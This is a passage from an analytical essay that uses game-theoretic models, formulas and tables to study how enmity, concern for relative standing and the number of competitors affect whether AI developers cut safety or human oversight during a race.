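A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster affects them all equally.

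In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find that level by working out what happens when one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e to the team if the AI succeeds, which has a probability of s. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
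- If the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The chance rises by ε and a disaster costs the team 1, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal. Setting se/μ equal to 1/n gives

s = μ/(en).

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever the enmity e is at most μ/n. With μ = 1, two teams choose complete safety up to an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 1, their safety level is 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose complete safety only up to an enmity of 0.2, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

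More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. If five teams are evenly matched, each will probably lose, and a losing team's safety cuts do it no harm. But a given cut adds ε/μ to a team's chance of winning however many teams there are. Each of the five therefore weighs the full benefit of a cut against a fifth of the added risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar effect. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but each lab considers only the risk that its speed adds to its own stake. In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months. Competition for the prize explains an estimated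 65 percent of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between the two cases, and the risk to other labs that each lab ignores explains the rest. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, competition for the prize explains only 44 percent. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so these shares are not estimates for real labs.

### Converting enmity into a weight

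Enmity and w are easy to confuse. Enmity measures how much worse a rival's success would be for a team than its own success would be, for whatever reason, including the money or influence the team loses. The weight w measures only how much the team minds its rival's payoff.

To convert one into the other for two teams, let l be the material payoff of the loser when the winner's AI succeeds. The winner gets 1, and both get 0 in a disaster. With a weight of w, winning is worth 1 − wl, losing is worth l − w, and a disaster is still worth 0. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, winning is worth 1, so each value has to be divided by 1 − wl. Losing is then worth (l − w)/(1 − wl). Setting this equal to 1 − e gives

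e = (1 + w)(1 − l)/(1 − wl).

If the loser gets 0.8, perhaps because a successful AI benefits nearly everyone, enmity is 0.2 even when w is zero. Enmity is zero at w = 0 only if losing is materially as good as winning. The next table shows the results for l = 0.8 and μ = 1.

| Weight (w) | Enmity (e) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 1 | 0% |
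| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

The teams start to cut safety when w exceeds 0.5. At complete safety, a team that wins instead of losing gains 0.2 and takes 0.2 from its rival, which together are worth 0.2 × (1 + w) to the team. A disaster costs the winning team 1 but also takes 0.8 from the rival, so the team counts its loss as only 1 − 0.8w. The team would have won half the time anyway, so the loss to compare with the gain is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8w). As w rises, the gain grows and the loss shrinks, and they are equal at w = 0.5, where 0.2 × 1.5 and 0.5 × 0.6 are both 0.3.

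If the teams did not count the rival's loss in a disaster as a gain, only the value of the prize would depend on w. The winner would lose the full 1 in a disaster, so cutting safety would be worthwhile only if 0.2 × (1 + w) exceeded 0.5, which requires w above 1.5. The teams would therefore choose complete safety at any weight up to 1.

Under this conversion, enmity exceeds 1 when w exceeds l, and it reaches 2 at w = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win. With l = 0.8, their analysis therefore doesn't cover weights between 0.8 and 1.

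We can only guess how high enmity gets in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They could do so without caring about relative standing. If a team can either let its rival succeed safely, which is worth 1 − e, or make sure of winning at some risk of disaster, it will accept any risk smaller than e. With l = 0.8, a team that gives standing zero weight would accept a risk of almost 20 percent, and one that gives it a weight of 0.5 would accept almost 50 percent.

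### The argument that the AI race is a stag hunt

Supporters of racing to AGI tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing is riskier and less rewarding than it looks, and that it makes the other side more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it is better described as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

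*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, turns this argument into a formula. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, and if neither does, both get 0. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9. A side that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its AI, which happens with probability p. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first AI affects the outcome.

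A side that builds alone expects a payoff of (1 − p) − 9p, which is negative when p is more than 10 percent, so above that point it is better not to build if the other side doesn't. If the other side does build, it is better to build as well, because the risk of disaster is the same whether or not a second side joins, and joining gives an even chance of winning. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is above. The crossover falls to 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50 percent if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good.

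The loser's payoff doesn't affect the crossover, because a side there is choosing between building alone and nobody building, and it doesn't lose the race in either case. The post's author uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash worries that a side that holds back would be helpless if the other built a safe AI in secret. That is a good reason to build if the other side is building, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

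This holds only if neither side cares about relative standing. When one side builds alone, the other loses, and a side with a positive weight w counts that loss in favour of building. If p is 20 percent, the material payoffs are 0 each if neither builds, −1 for a lone builder, −2.6 for its rival and −1.8 each if both build. Building alone lowers a side's own payoff by 1 and its rival's by 2.6, so building dominates when w is above 1/2.6, or about 0.385. The threshold now also depends on the loser's payoff. If losing were worth −4 instead of −1, building alone would lower the rival's payoff by 5, and the threshold would fall to 0.2.

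A higher weight also changes how likely a disaster has to be before the game becomes a stag hunt. The next table shows this crossover for the original payoffs of 1, −1 and −9.

| Weight (w) | Chance of disaster at the crossover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

Ash's figure would be about right for a side with a weight slightly above 0.8. So two people who agree on the risk and severity of a disaster can still disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because they disagree about how much each side minds the other's success.

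The result changes again if a disaster's effect on the rival doesn't count. Building alone then counts as an expected loss of only 0.8 for the rival (an 80 percent chance of losing 1). The threshold is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so building never dominates at a weight of 1 or less.

The post's author limits the claim in several ways. An agreement not to build would be feasible only in the game-theoretic sense, which ignores politics and personalities. Even in a stag hunt, each side must be sure the other will comply, and the author considers verification and assurance the hard part. If the losing side's AI could also cause a disaster, holding back might be best whatever the rival did. And if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides could prefer a race to a pause when the risk is very small.

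Much also depends on how bad a disaster is compared with winning. One reader replied that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future. That would put the crossover at 50 percent even at w = 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against relying much on the numbers in their payoff tables beyond their order. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but w* depends on the amounts.

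Under different assumptions, a bad enough disaster can make pausing the best choice even if the rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races has a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, and a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that racing dominates when the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing dominates when the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, and in between the game is a stag hunt. The model includes no weight on standing. With a weight of 1, the disaster would not affect either state's choice, and both would race however bad it was.

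The 15 percent is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those answers are about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the risk a pause would remove.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three-part pattern for two firms that can change speed at any time. The more capable the leading firm's AI is relative to the state of safety research, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, slowing down to let safety research catch up is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. In the model, the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain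 if the firms also gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

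## Choosing whom competitors compare themselves with

So far, each competitor has had only one rival and has given every unit of that rival's payoff the same weight, w. Real competitors may hate being behind without caring much about being ahead, and most have several rivals. A modeller therefore has to decide how competitors compare payoffs and with whom. In the running example, either decision can determine whether cutting oversight is ever dominant.

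### Disliking being behind

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a function that separates feelings about being behind from feelings about being ahead. For two players, it is

utility = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead.

The shortfall is how far a player is behind and the lead is how far it is ahead, so at least one of them is always zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being ahead and dislike being behind at least as much. They keep β, the weight on the lead, below 1, because at 1 a player would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar. They put no upper limit on α, the weight on the shortfall.

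A player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so reduces the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 4, that is 1.25 dollars, so the player would pay up to 0.80 dollars to reduce its rival's payoff by one dollar, which corresponds to a w of 0.8. In general, w = α/(1 + α), so α plays the same role as k in the earlier notation, but only while the player is behind.

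These are a competitor's utilities in the running example:

| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 10 | 6 − 3α |
| **Cut** | 9 − 3β | 5 |

If the rival cuts oversight, a competitor does better by cutting it too when α is above 1/3. If the rival keeps oversight, keeping it gives 10 and cutting it gives at most 9, since β isn't negative. Cutting is therefore never dominant, however much the competitor hates being behind. When α is above 1/3 for both competitors, the game is a stag hunt. They may both cut oversight, but only because each expects the other to.

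How likely that is depends on both parameters. With an α of 1 and a β of 0, a competitor that keeps oversight gains 1 if its rival also keeps it and loses 2 if its rival cuts it. The competitor should keep oversight only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it also dislikes being ahead, with a β of 0.5, the gain rises to 2.5 and it needs to be only about 44 percent sure.

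Cutting is dominant only if β is negative, which means that the competitor enjoys being ahead. Cutting is better against a rival that keeps oversight when each unit of lead is worth more than 1/3 of a unit of the competitor's own payoff. For cutting to be better against a rival that also cuts, the dislike of being behind must be above 1/3 too. A competitor that enjoys leading this much but hardly minds trailing would cut only against a rival that keeps oversight, as in chicken. When the pleasure and the dislike are equally strong, the function is linear again, and 1/3 is the k that corresponds to the familiar w of 0.25.

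Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never negative. They believe that some people like being better off than others, but they leave these people out because they have almost no effect on the equilibrium in the experiments they study. In the running example, however, such people matter a great deal, because only they would cut oversight against a rival they trusted to keep it. A modeller who borrows the function unchanged therefore rules out dominance by assumption.

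The function may still describe many competitors better than w does. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that people mind being behind more than being ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result that fits that pattern.

A dislike of being behind is also enough to spread a race that someone else starts. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some conditions, a single selfish player can lead many fair-minded ones to behave selfishly. Suppose that B cares only about its own payoff and that cutting oversight costs it 3 instead of 5, perhaps because its products are less sensitive to errors. B gains 1 by cutting whatever A does, so it cuts. If A keeps oversight, A gets 6 and B gets 11. If A cuts as well, A gets 5 and B gets 7. Cutting lowers A's payoff by 1 but narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so A cuts if its α is above 1/3. If B had kept oversight,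 A would have kept it too, and both would have got 10.

### Comparing ratios or ranks

A competitor might care about percentages instead of differences. Firms often watch their market share, and Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states care about relative percentage gains. Suppose that a competitor would give up at most w percent of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 1 percent. Logarithms turn the percentage changes in the running example's payoffs into amounts that we can divide, as before:

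- log(10/9)/log(10/6) = 0.21 against a rival that keeps oversight
- log(6/5)/log(9/5) = 0.31 against a rival that cuts it.

Cutting is dominant above 0.31, and the game is chicken between the two thresholds. Both thresholds now depend on the base payoff. If it were 1,000 instead of 10, they would both be almost exactly 0.25, because comparing ratios gives nearly the same result as comparing differences when changes are small relative to the payoffs. Ratios also make no sense when payoffs are zero or negative, as they are when both competitors cut oversight and each cut does a shared harm of 4.

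If competitors compare themselves only by rank, the size of the lead has no effect. Suppose finishing first is worth a bonus of v and a tie is worth half of it. A competitor that cuts oversight moves from a tie to first place or from last place to a tie. Either way it gains v/2 and loses 1, so cutting is dominant when v is above 2. The same holds if the competitor's own cost is 50 and the transfer is 49, because it still loses 1 and still moves up a place. The linear threshold, by contrast, would fall from 0.25 to 0.02, because the rival now loses 49 instead of 4. Rank suits a contest for a single contract, but not a market where a close second earns almost as much as the winner.

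### When a cut takes a little from every rival

Now suppose that there are N competitors. One that cuts oversight still loses 5 and gains 4, but it takes the 4 in equal parts from its N − 1 rivals. It compares itself with their average, so its utility is its own payoff minus w times the average payoff of its rivals. Cutting lowers its own payoff by c − t and the average by t/(N − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

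w* = (N − 1)(c/t − 1).

In the running example, each extra rival raises the threshold by 0.25.

| Competitors (N) | Loss to each rival | Lone cutter's lead | Threshold (w*) | Same threshold as k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.25 | None |

With five competitors, one that cuts oversight alone loses 1, but so does each of its rivals, so it gains no lead, and with six it falls behind. With five or more competitors, cutting does not dominate at any weight up to 1.

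The last column also gives the α at which mutual cutting becomes an equilibrium for competitors that only dislike being behind. With four competitors, α has to be above 3. Some people may meet this condition, since Fehr and Schmidt think behaviour in experiments implies an α as high as 4 for at least a few people. With five competitors, no α is high enough, because a lone keeper ends up with 6, the same as each of the others.

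The result depends on averaging rivals' payoffs. If a competitor subtracted w times each rival's payoff, its cut would reduce the rivals' combined payoff by 4 however many there were, and the threshold would stay at 0.25. But its concern for standing would then grow with the size of the industry. With six competitors and a weight of 0.25, it would welcome a loss of one unit to everyone, itself included, because it would count its five rivals' losses as a gain of 1.25. Fehr and Schmidt divide by the number of other players so that the importance of inequality, relative to a player's own payoff, stays the same in groups of any size.

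Shared harm stays the same for each competitor however many rivals there are. If each cut causes a shared harm of h, the threshold is (c + h − t)/(t/(N − 1) + h). When h is 4, the threshold rises from 0.625 with two competitors to 0.83 with three and 1 with five. When h is 40, it starts at 0.93 and is still only 1.02 with a hundred competitors. The threshold reaches 1 at N = 5 in both cases because a harm that hits everyone equally doesn't affect anyone's lead.

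### When one rival is the benchmark

A laboratory may compare itself only with one famous rival instead of the industry average. If its cut in oversight takes all 4 units from that rival, the other firms don't affect the threshold, which is 0.25 whether the industry has two members or fifty. Suppose ten firms form five pairs, and each firm compares itself only with its partner and takes customers only from it. They would behave like five separate duopolies, and at a weight of 0.3, all ten would cut oversight and each would end up with 5.

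In between, the benchmark rival bears some share σ of the transfer, and the threshold is

w* = (c/t − 1)/σ.

If the benchmark rival bears half of what the cutter takes, the threshold weight is 0.5, and if it bears a quarter, the threshold is 1. Cutting can therefore be dominant at a weight below 1 only if that rival bears more than a quarter. The formula for an average is the special case in which every rival bears an equal share, 1/(N − 1). In that case, comparing with the average or the market leader gives the same threshold, since both lose the same amount. If the cutter takes everything from firms it doesn't compare itself with, no weight makes up for its own loss.

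Besides counting the firms in an industry, an analyst therefore has to find out which rival a competitor watches and how much of the competitor's extra business would come from that rival. For example, an AI laboratory might compare itself with another laboratory but win most of its new customers from software firms that don't build AI models. The threshold would then be high even if there were only two laboratories.

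Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of reference group "ultimately an empirical question". They expect it to depend on the social context and on how noticeable and socially close particular people are. In the laboratory, they could assume that players compare themselves with everyone in the same game, because the players entered as equals who knew nothing about one another. That assumption is harder to defend for companies and governments, which know a lot about their rivals.

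### The dispute over Snidal's result

The rising threshold agrees with Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less with more than two competitors. Snidal also allowed that relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more central than the rest. The formula with σ gives one reason why, since a hundred smaller states hardly change the thresholds of the two largest if those two mainly take from each other and mainly compare themselves with each other.

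Realists did not accept the result. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

Mosher challenged two other assumptions, arguing that states compare percentages and pointing out that new states now come from the break-up of old ones. With these changes, he found that relative gains can still hinder cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

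In the running example, suppose that B splits into two firms with a payoff of 5 each, and that A's cut to oversight takes 2 from each of them. Each loses 40 percent, as B would have before the split. If firms compare percentages, A's threshold when the others keep oversight is therefore still 0.21. If instead a third firm with a payoff of 10 enters the market, each rival loses only 20 percent and the threshold rises to 0.47. If firms compare differences, the threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 in both cases. An analyst who expects the breakup of a large AI company to calm a race is therefore assuming that rivals compare differences, not percentages.

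A further objection concerns public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who don't contribute. A research project listed on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, set out to extend Snidal's model beyond what it described as a limit of two cooperating actors. According to the project description, his conclusions are wrong for public goods among more actors. The evidence cited is weak, since it is the applicant's own master's dissertation. But restraint that prevents a shared disaster is a public good, and the claim is somewhat plausible given the numbers above, because when the shared harm is 40, going from two competitors to a hundred barely changes the threshold.

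### Why more competitors can still mean more danger

In AI race models, adding competitors tends to make things worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams start to cut safety at lower levels of enmity as the number of teams rises. Gan finds the same tendency among AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. A higher hurdle means a faster race, and the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month for two labs to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

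Adding labs raises the hurdle for two reasons. In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so with more labs, each is responsible for a smaller part of the danger and counts only that part. Each lab also has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
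| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

The 95 percent is the most the model allows, since labs always spend 5 percent on safety. If every lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, a lab's incentive to race for the prize is strongest with three labs. It weakens as more enter, so each lab may slow down. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

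Snidal and the race models reach opposite conclusions because they differ on who bears the loss from a cut. In the running example, the cutter bears all of its own loss, and only the harm to each rival shrinks as the number of rivals grows. In the race models, the cutter's own loss shrinks too, because a team that cuts safety suffers for it only if it wins, and a lab that speeds up counts only its share of the danger.

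We can see the effect by changing the running example so that each cut does 10 in damage, split equally among all N competitors. With two competitors, the cutter bears 5, as before. The cutter still takes a total of 4 from its rivals, an equal amount from each, and the rivals now bear their share of the damage too.

| Competitors (N) | Threshold if the cutter bears a cost of 5 | Threshold if all share damage of 10 |
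|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.67 |

With three competitors, one that cuts oversight bears only 3.33 of the damage and takes 4 from the others, so it gains by cutting even if it puts no weight on standing. If everyone cuts, everyone ends up with zero. The weight on standing matters less with more competitors, as Snidal found, but here they would race to cut oversight even without it. The automation race that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe works the same way, since each firm bears only its share of the lost demand.

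Before using the number of competitors to predict cuts in human oversight, an analyst should ask what happens to a firm whose unsupervised AI makes a mistake. If the firm loses its own customers and pays the damages, having more rivals makes firms less likely to cut oversight to improve their relative standing. If customers lose trust in the whole industry, having more rivals makes cutting oversight more attractive to every firm.

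Other models suggest that the number of competitors isn't decisive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was.

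The argument extends to any number of firms, because each knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one still going would choose to stop too. The stopping point may still depend on the number of firms, because a firm with a fifth of the market has more of the market left to win than a firm with half.

Competition can also make firms wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience at no cost, and then too few enter.

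### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the fullest treatment of market structure. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom (their word for an existential catastrophe) but delays AGI. Shifting resources from safety to speed is similar to moving staff from reviewing an AI system's work to extending what it can do.

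They first ask what happens when the same total resources are split among more firms. The industry as a whole shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does. Because total resources are unchanged, the added danger comes entirely from how firms divide them between safety and speed. In Gan's calculation, by contrast, each new lab adds its own computing power.

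Firms expect to gain from AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but they race even when there are more. Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains why in an account by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so a firm whose rivals are racing may as well try to win.

A simpler game with made-up numbers has the same feature. Suppose n firms race for a prize worth 10, each with an equal chance of winning, and there is a 20 percent risk of a disaster that leaves no prize and takes 10 from every firm. Each firm expects 0.8 × 10/n − 0.2 × 10, or 8/n − 2. That is positive with three firms (0.67), zero with four, and negative with five (−0.4). But a firm that drops out while the other four race expects −2, so all five stay in. The risk of disaster is fixed in this game, whereas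 in the full model it rises as the industry fragments.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to the account by UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

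Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer pace. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all the firms can be better off. In Gan's model, however, when one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is enough for the rival to follow. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times what a lab keeps regardless, and with four, more than 8 times.

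Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe firms that want the benefits of being first and fear a catastrophe that would hit everyone. They don't include standing among the firms' motives in their abstract or in the UChicago Harris account, so the danger from fragmentation doesn't depend on a positive w.

Adding a weight w on standing would make the prize worth more to each firm, but the increase would be smaller with more firms. If one of n firms wins a prize worth V that would otherwise have gone to a rival, its own payoff rises by V and its rivals' average payoff falls by V/(n − 1). The win is therefore worth V × (1 + w/(n − 1)) to the firm. At a weight of 0.5, concern for standing adds 50 percent to the prize's value when there are two firms, but only 12.5 percent when there are five.

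## Checking whether behaviour jumps at the threshold

In the two-choice game, a competitor either keeps all of its human oversight or cuts all of it, so its behaviour has to jump when its weight passes 0.25. Real firms can cut a little, for example by no longer reviewing the safest tenth of their AI agents' work. If they do, the change at the threshold may be gradual, in which case an error in estimating the threshold matters much less.

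### Cutting part of the oversight

Let x be the share of its oversight that a competitor cuts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The cut takes tx from the rival and costs the competitor

ax + bx²/2.

The marginal cost of cutting oversight rises steadily from *a* per unit at the start to *a* + *b* per unit for the last of the oversight. A firm would face roughly this pattern of costs if it stopped checking its safest tasks first.

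Cutting a little more brings the competitor t per unit and takes t from its rival, which is worth another wt. The competitor goes on cutting until this gain, (1 + w)t, equals the cost, a + bx. The best share to cut is therefore

x = ((1 + w)t − a)/b

once this is positive, and zero before that. The rival's choice doesn't appear in the formula, so the best share is the same whatever the rival does. With t = 4, a = 5 and b = 10, it is (4w − 1)/10.

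| Weight (w) | Share of oversight cut | Each competitor's payoff if both do this |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9.45 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 8.80 |
| 1 | 30% | 8.05 |

The competitor starts cutting oversight at a weight of 0.25, but the cuts grow gradually from zero, and the race wastes very little just above the threshold. How fast they grow depends on b. If b were 2, the competitor would cut half its oversight at a weight of 0.5 and all of it at 0.75. If b were zero, it would go from cutting nothing to cutting everything at 0.25.

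Huang and colleagues find the same pattern for their lone worker. In their basic model, the worker's utility is linear in the share of tasks delegated to AI, so the worker delegates everything or nothing. Adding a cost that grows with the square of that share creates a range in between where the worker delegates only some tasks. Their formulas imply that checking can fall gradually to zero even in the basic model, if a worker who already delegates everything slowly gets worse at catching errors.

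Partial cuts also affect how an analyst should use c, the cost of cutting everything. With a = 5 and b = 10, c is 10, and the two-choice formula gives a threshold of 10/4 − 1 = 1.5. An analyst who considered only cutting everything or nothing would expect no cuts at any weight up to 1, but the competitor would start cutting at 0.25.

Suppose instead that a is 3 and b is 4, so that a full cut costs 5, as in the running example. A competitor that doesn't care about its rival then cuts a quarter of its oversight, one with a weight of 0.25 cuts half, and one with a weight of 0.75 cuts all of it. With this cost function, the two-choice threshold is always halfway between the weight at which a competitor starts cutting and the weight at which it cuts everything.

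### What restores a jump

Some of the gain from cutting oversight may come only when the last human check is removed. Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a program in 10 minutes, and two people then review it one after the other, taking four hours each. Dropping one reviewer shortens the process from 8 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 10 minutes, which roughly doubles the speed. Dropping the other as well shortens it to 10 minutes, which is 25 times faster still.

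In the example with a = 5 and b = 10, suppose that removing the last check takes a further 2 from the rival, making 6 in all. Compared with keeping all oversight, a full cut now adds 6(1 + w) − 10 to the competitor's utility, while the best partial cut adds (4w − 1)²/20. The partial cut is better until w reaches about 0.69, by which point it has gradually grown to 18 percent of oversight. Above that weight, the competitor cuts all its oversight. If both competitors do this, each one's payoff drops from about 9 to 0. The small earlier cuts would give an observer little warning of this drop.

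Fixed costs have a similar effect. A firm that keeps any human reviewers has to train them, maintain their tools and have someone on call, however little they review. If a firm saves 4 by having no reviewers, and there is no extra gain in speed, it has cut 11 percent of its oversight when the weight on relative payoffs reaches about 0.51, and then it jumps to cutting all of it.

Economists have found such jumps in models of automation. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task leaves human work as a bottleneck, which disappears only when the whole task can be automated. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models tasks whose qualities multiply, so that doing one badly lowers the value of the rest. Firms may then have to automate several tasks at once, even though the machines improve smoothly. These models cover production rather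 than the supervision of AI, but human approval is also a step that the rest of the work has to wait for.

Whether such a jump counts as a tipping point depends on the definition. Lamberson and Page count any discontinuity, including one where a gradual change in one variable makes another jump. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, also require feedback that reinforces the change and persistence that makes it hard to reverse. The running example meets only Lamberson and Page's definition, because a competitor would restore its oversight if its weight fell back below 0.25.

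The stag hunt that gives each competitor 5.5 when both cut oversight meets the stricter definition. If both weights rise slowly from zero, both competitors keep oversight until the weights reach 0.25. If the weights then fall, each competitor faces a rival that has already cut oversight, so neither restores it until its own weight is below 0.14.

Loss of skill could also make a cut in oversight hard to reverse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who delegate more when AI does better than they do, and who lose skill on the tasks they delegate. They end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. With the paper's default values, a person as skilled as the AI, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, ends up unskilled if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8,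 the limit is 11 percent. The model describes people who do the tasks themselves, and its functional forms are chosen for convenience. But if reviewers lose skill in the same way, then after a firm cuts half its reviews, the remaining half may catch fewer errors, so the firm would lose less by cutting those too.

### Many competitors with different weights

Even if each competitor's behaviour jumps at the threshold, the change across an industry can look gradual. Suppose a hundred firms form fifty pairs, each with the payoffs of the running example and only two choices. If all the firms have the same weight, they all cut oversight as soon as that weight passes 0.25. If their weights are instead spread evenly over a range of 0.2, the share of firms that cut rises with the average weight, from none at 0.15 to a quarter at 0.2, half at 0.25, three quarters at 0.3 and all at 0.35.

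Differences between tasks have the same effect inside one firm. Huang and colleagues find that the boundaries between ways of working become smoother when tasks vary in difficulty, because a worker may check the output on some tasks and not on others. The cost function with a and b can describe such a firm. Each task goes from checked to unchecked in one step, but different tasks switch at different weights. A smooth decline in oversight across an industry is therefore not evidence that any particular firm or task will change gradually.

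The spread in firms' weights may not smooth the curve if each cut makes the next more likely. Suppose the threshold falls evenly from 0.25 when no firm has cut oversight to 0.14 when all have, as it roughly would if firms met rivals at random in the stag hunt above. When 10 percent of firms cut, the threshold falls by about 0.011. If weights are spread over a range of 0.2, that leads another 5.5 percent of firms to cut, then about 3 percent, and the process dies out. If the range is 0.1, the first 10 percent lead another 11 percent to cut, who lead still more to do so, until every firm has cut. Abrams and colleagues state the same condition for feedback in general: a change becomes self-propelling if each unit of it causes at least one more.

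### How errors in c and t move the threshold

In the running example, c exceeds t by only 1. A 10 percent error in c is half of that difference, so it changes the threshold, c/t − 1, by 50 percent.

| Error | Own cost (c) | Transfer (t) | Threshold (w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| c 10% lower | 4.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| c 10% higher | 5.5 | 4 | 0.375 |
| t 10% higher | 5 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
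| t 10% lower | 5 | 3.6 | 0.39 |

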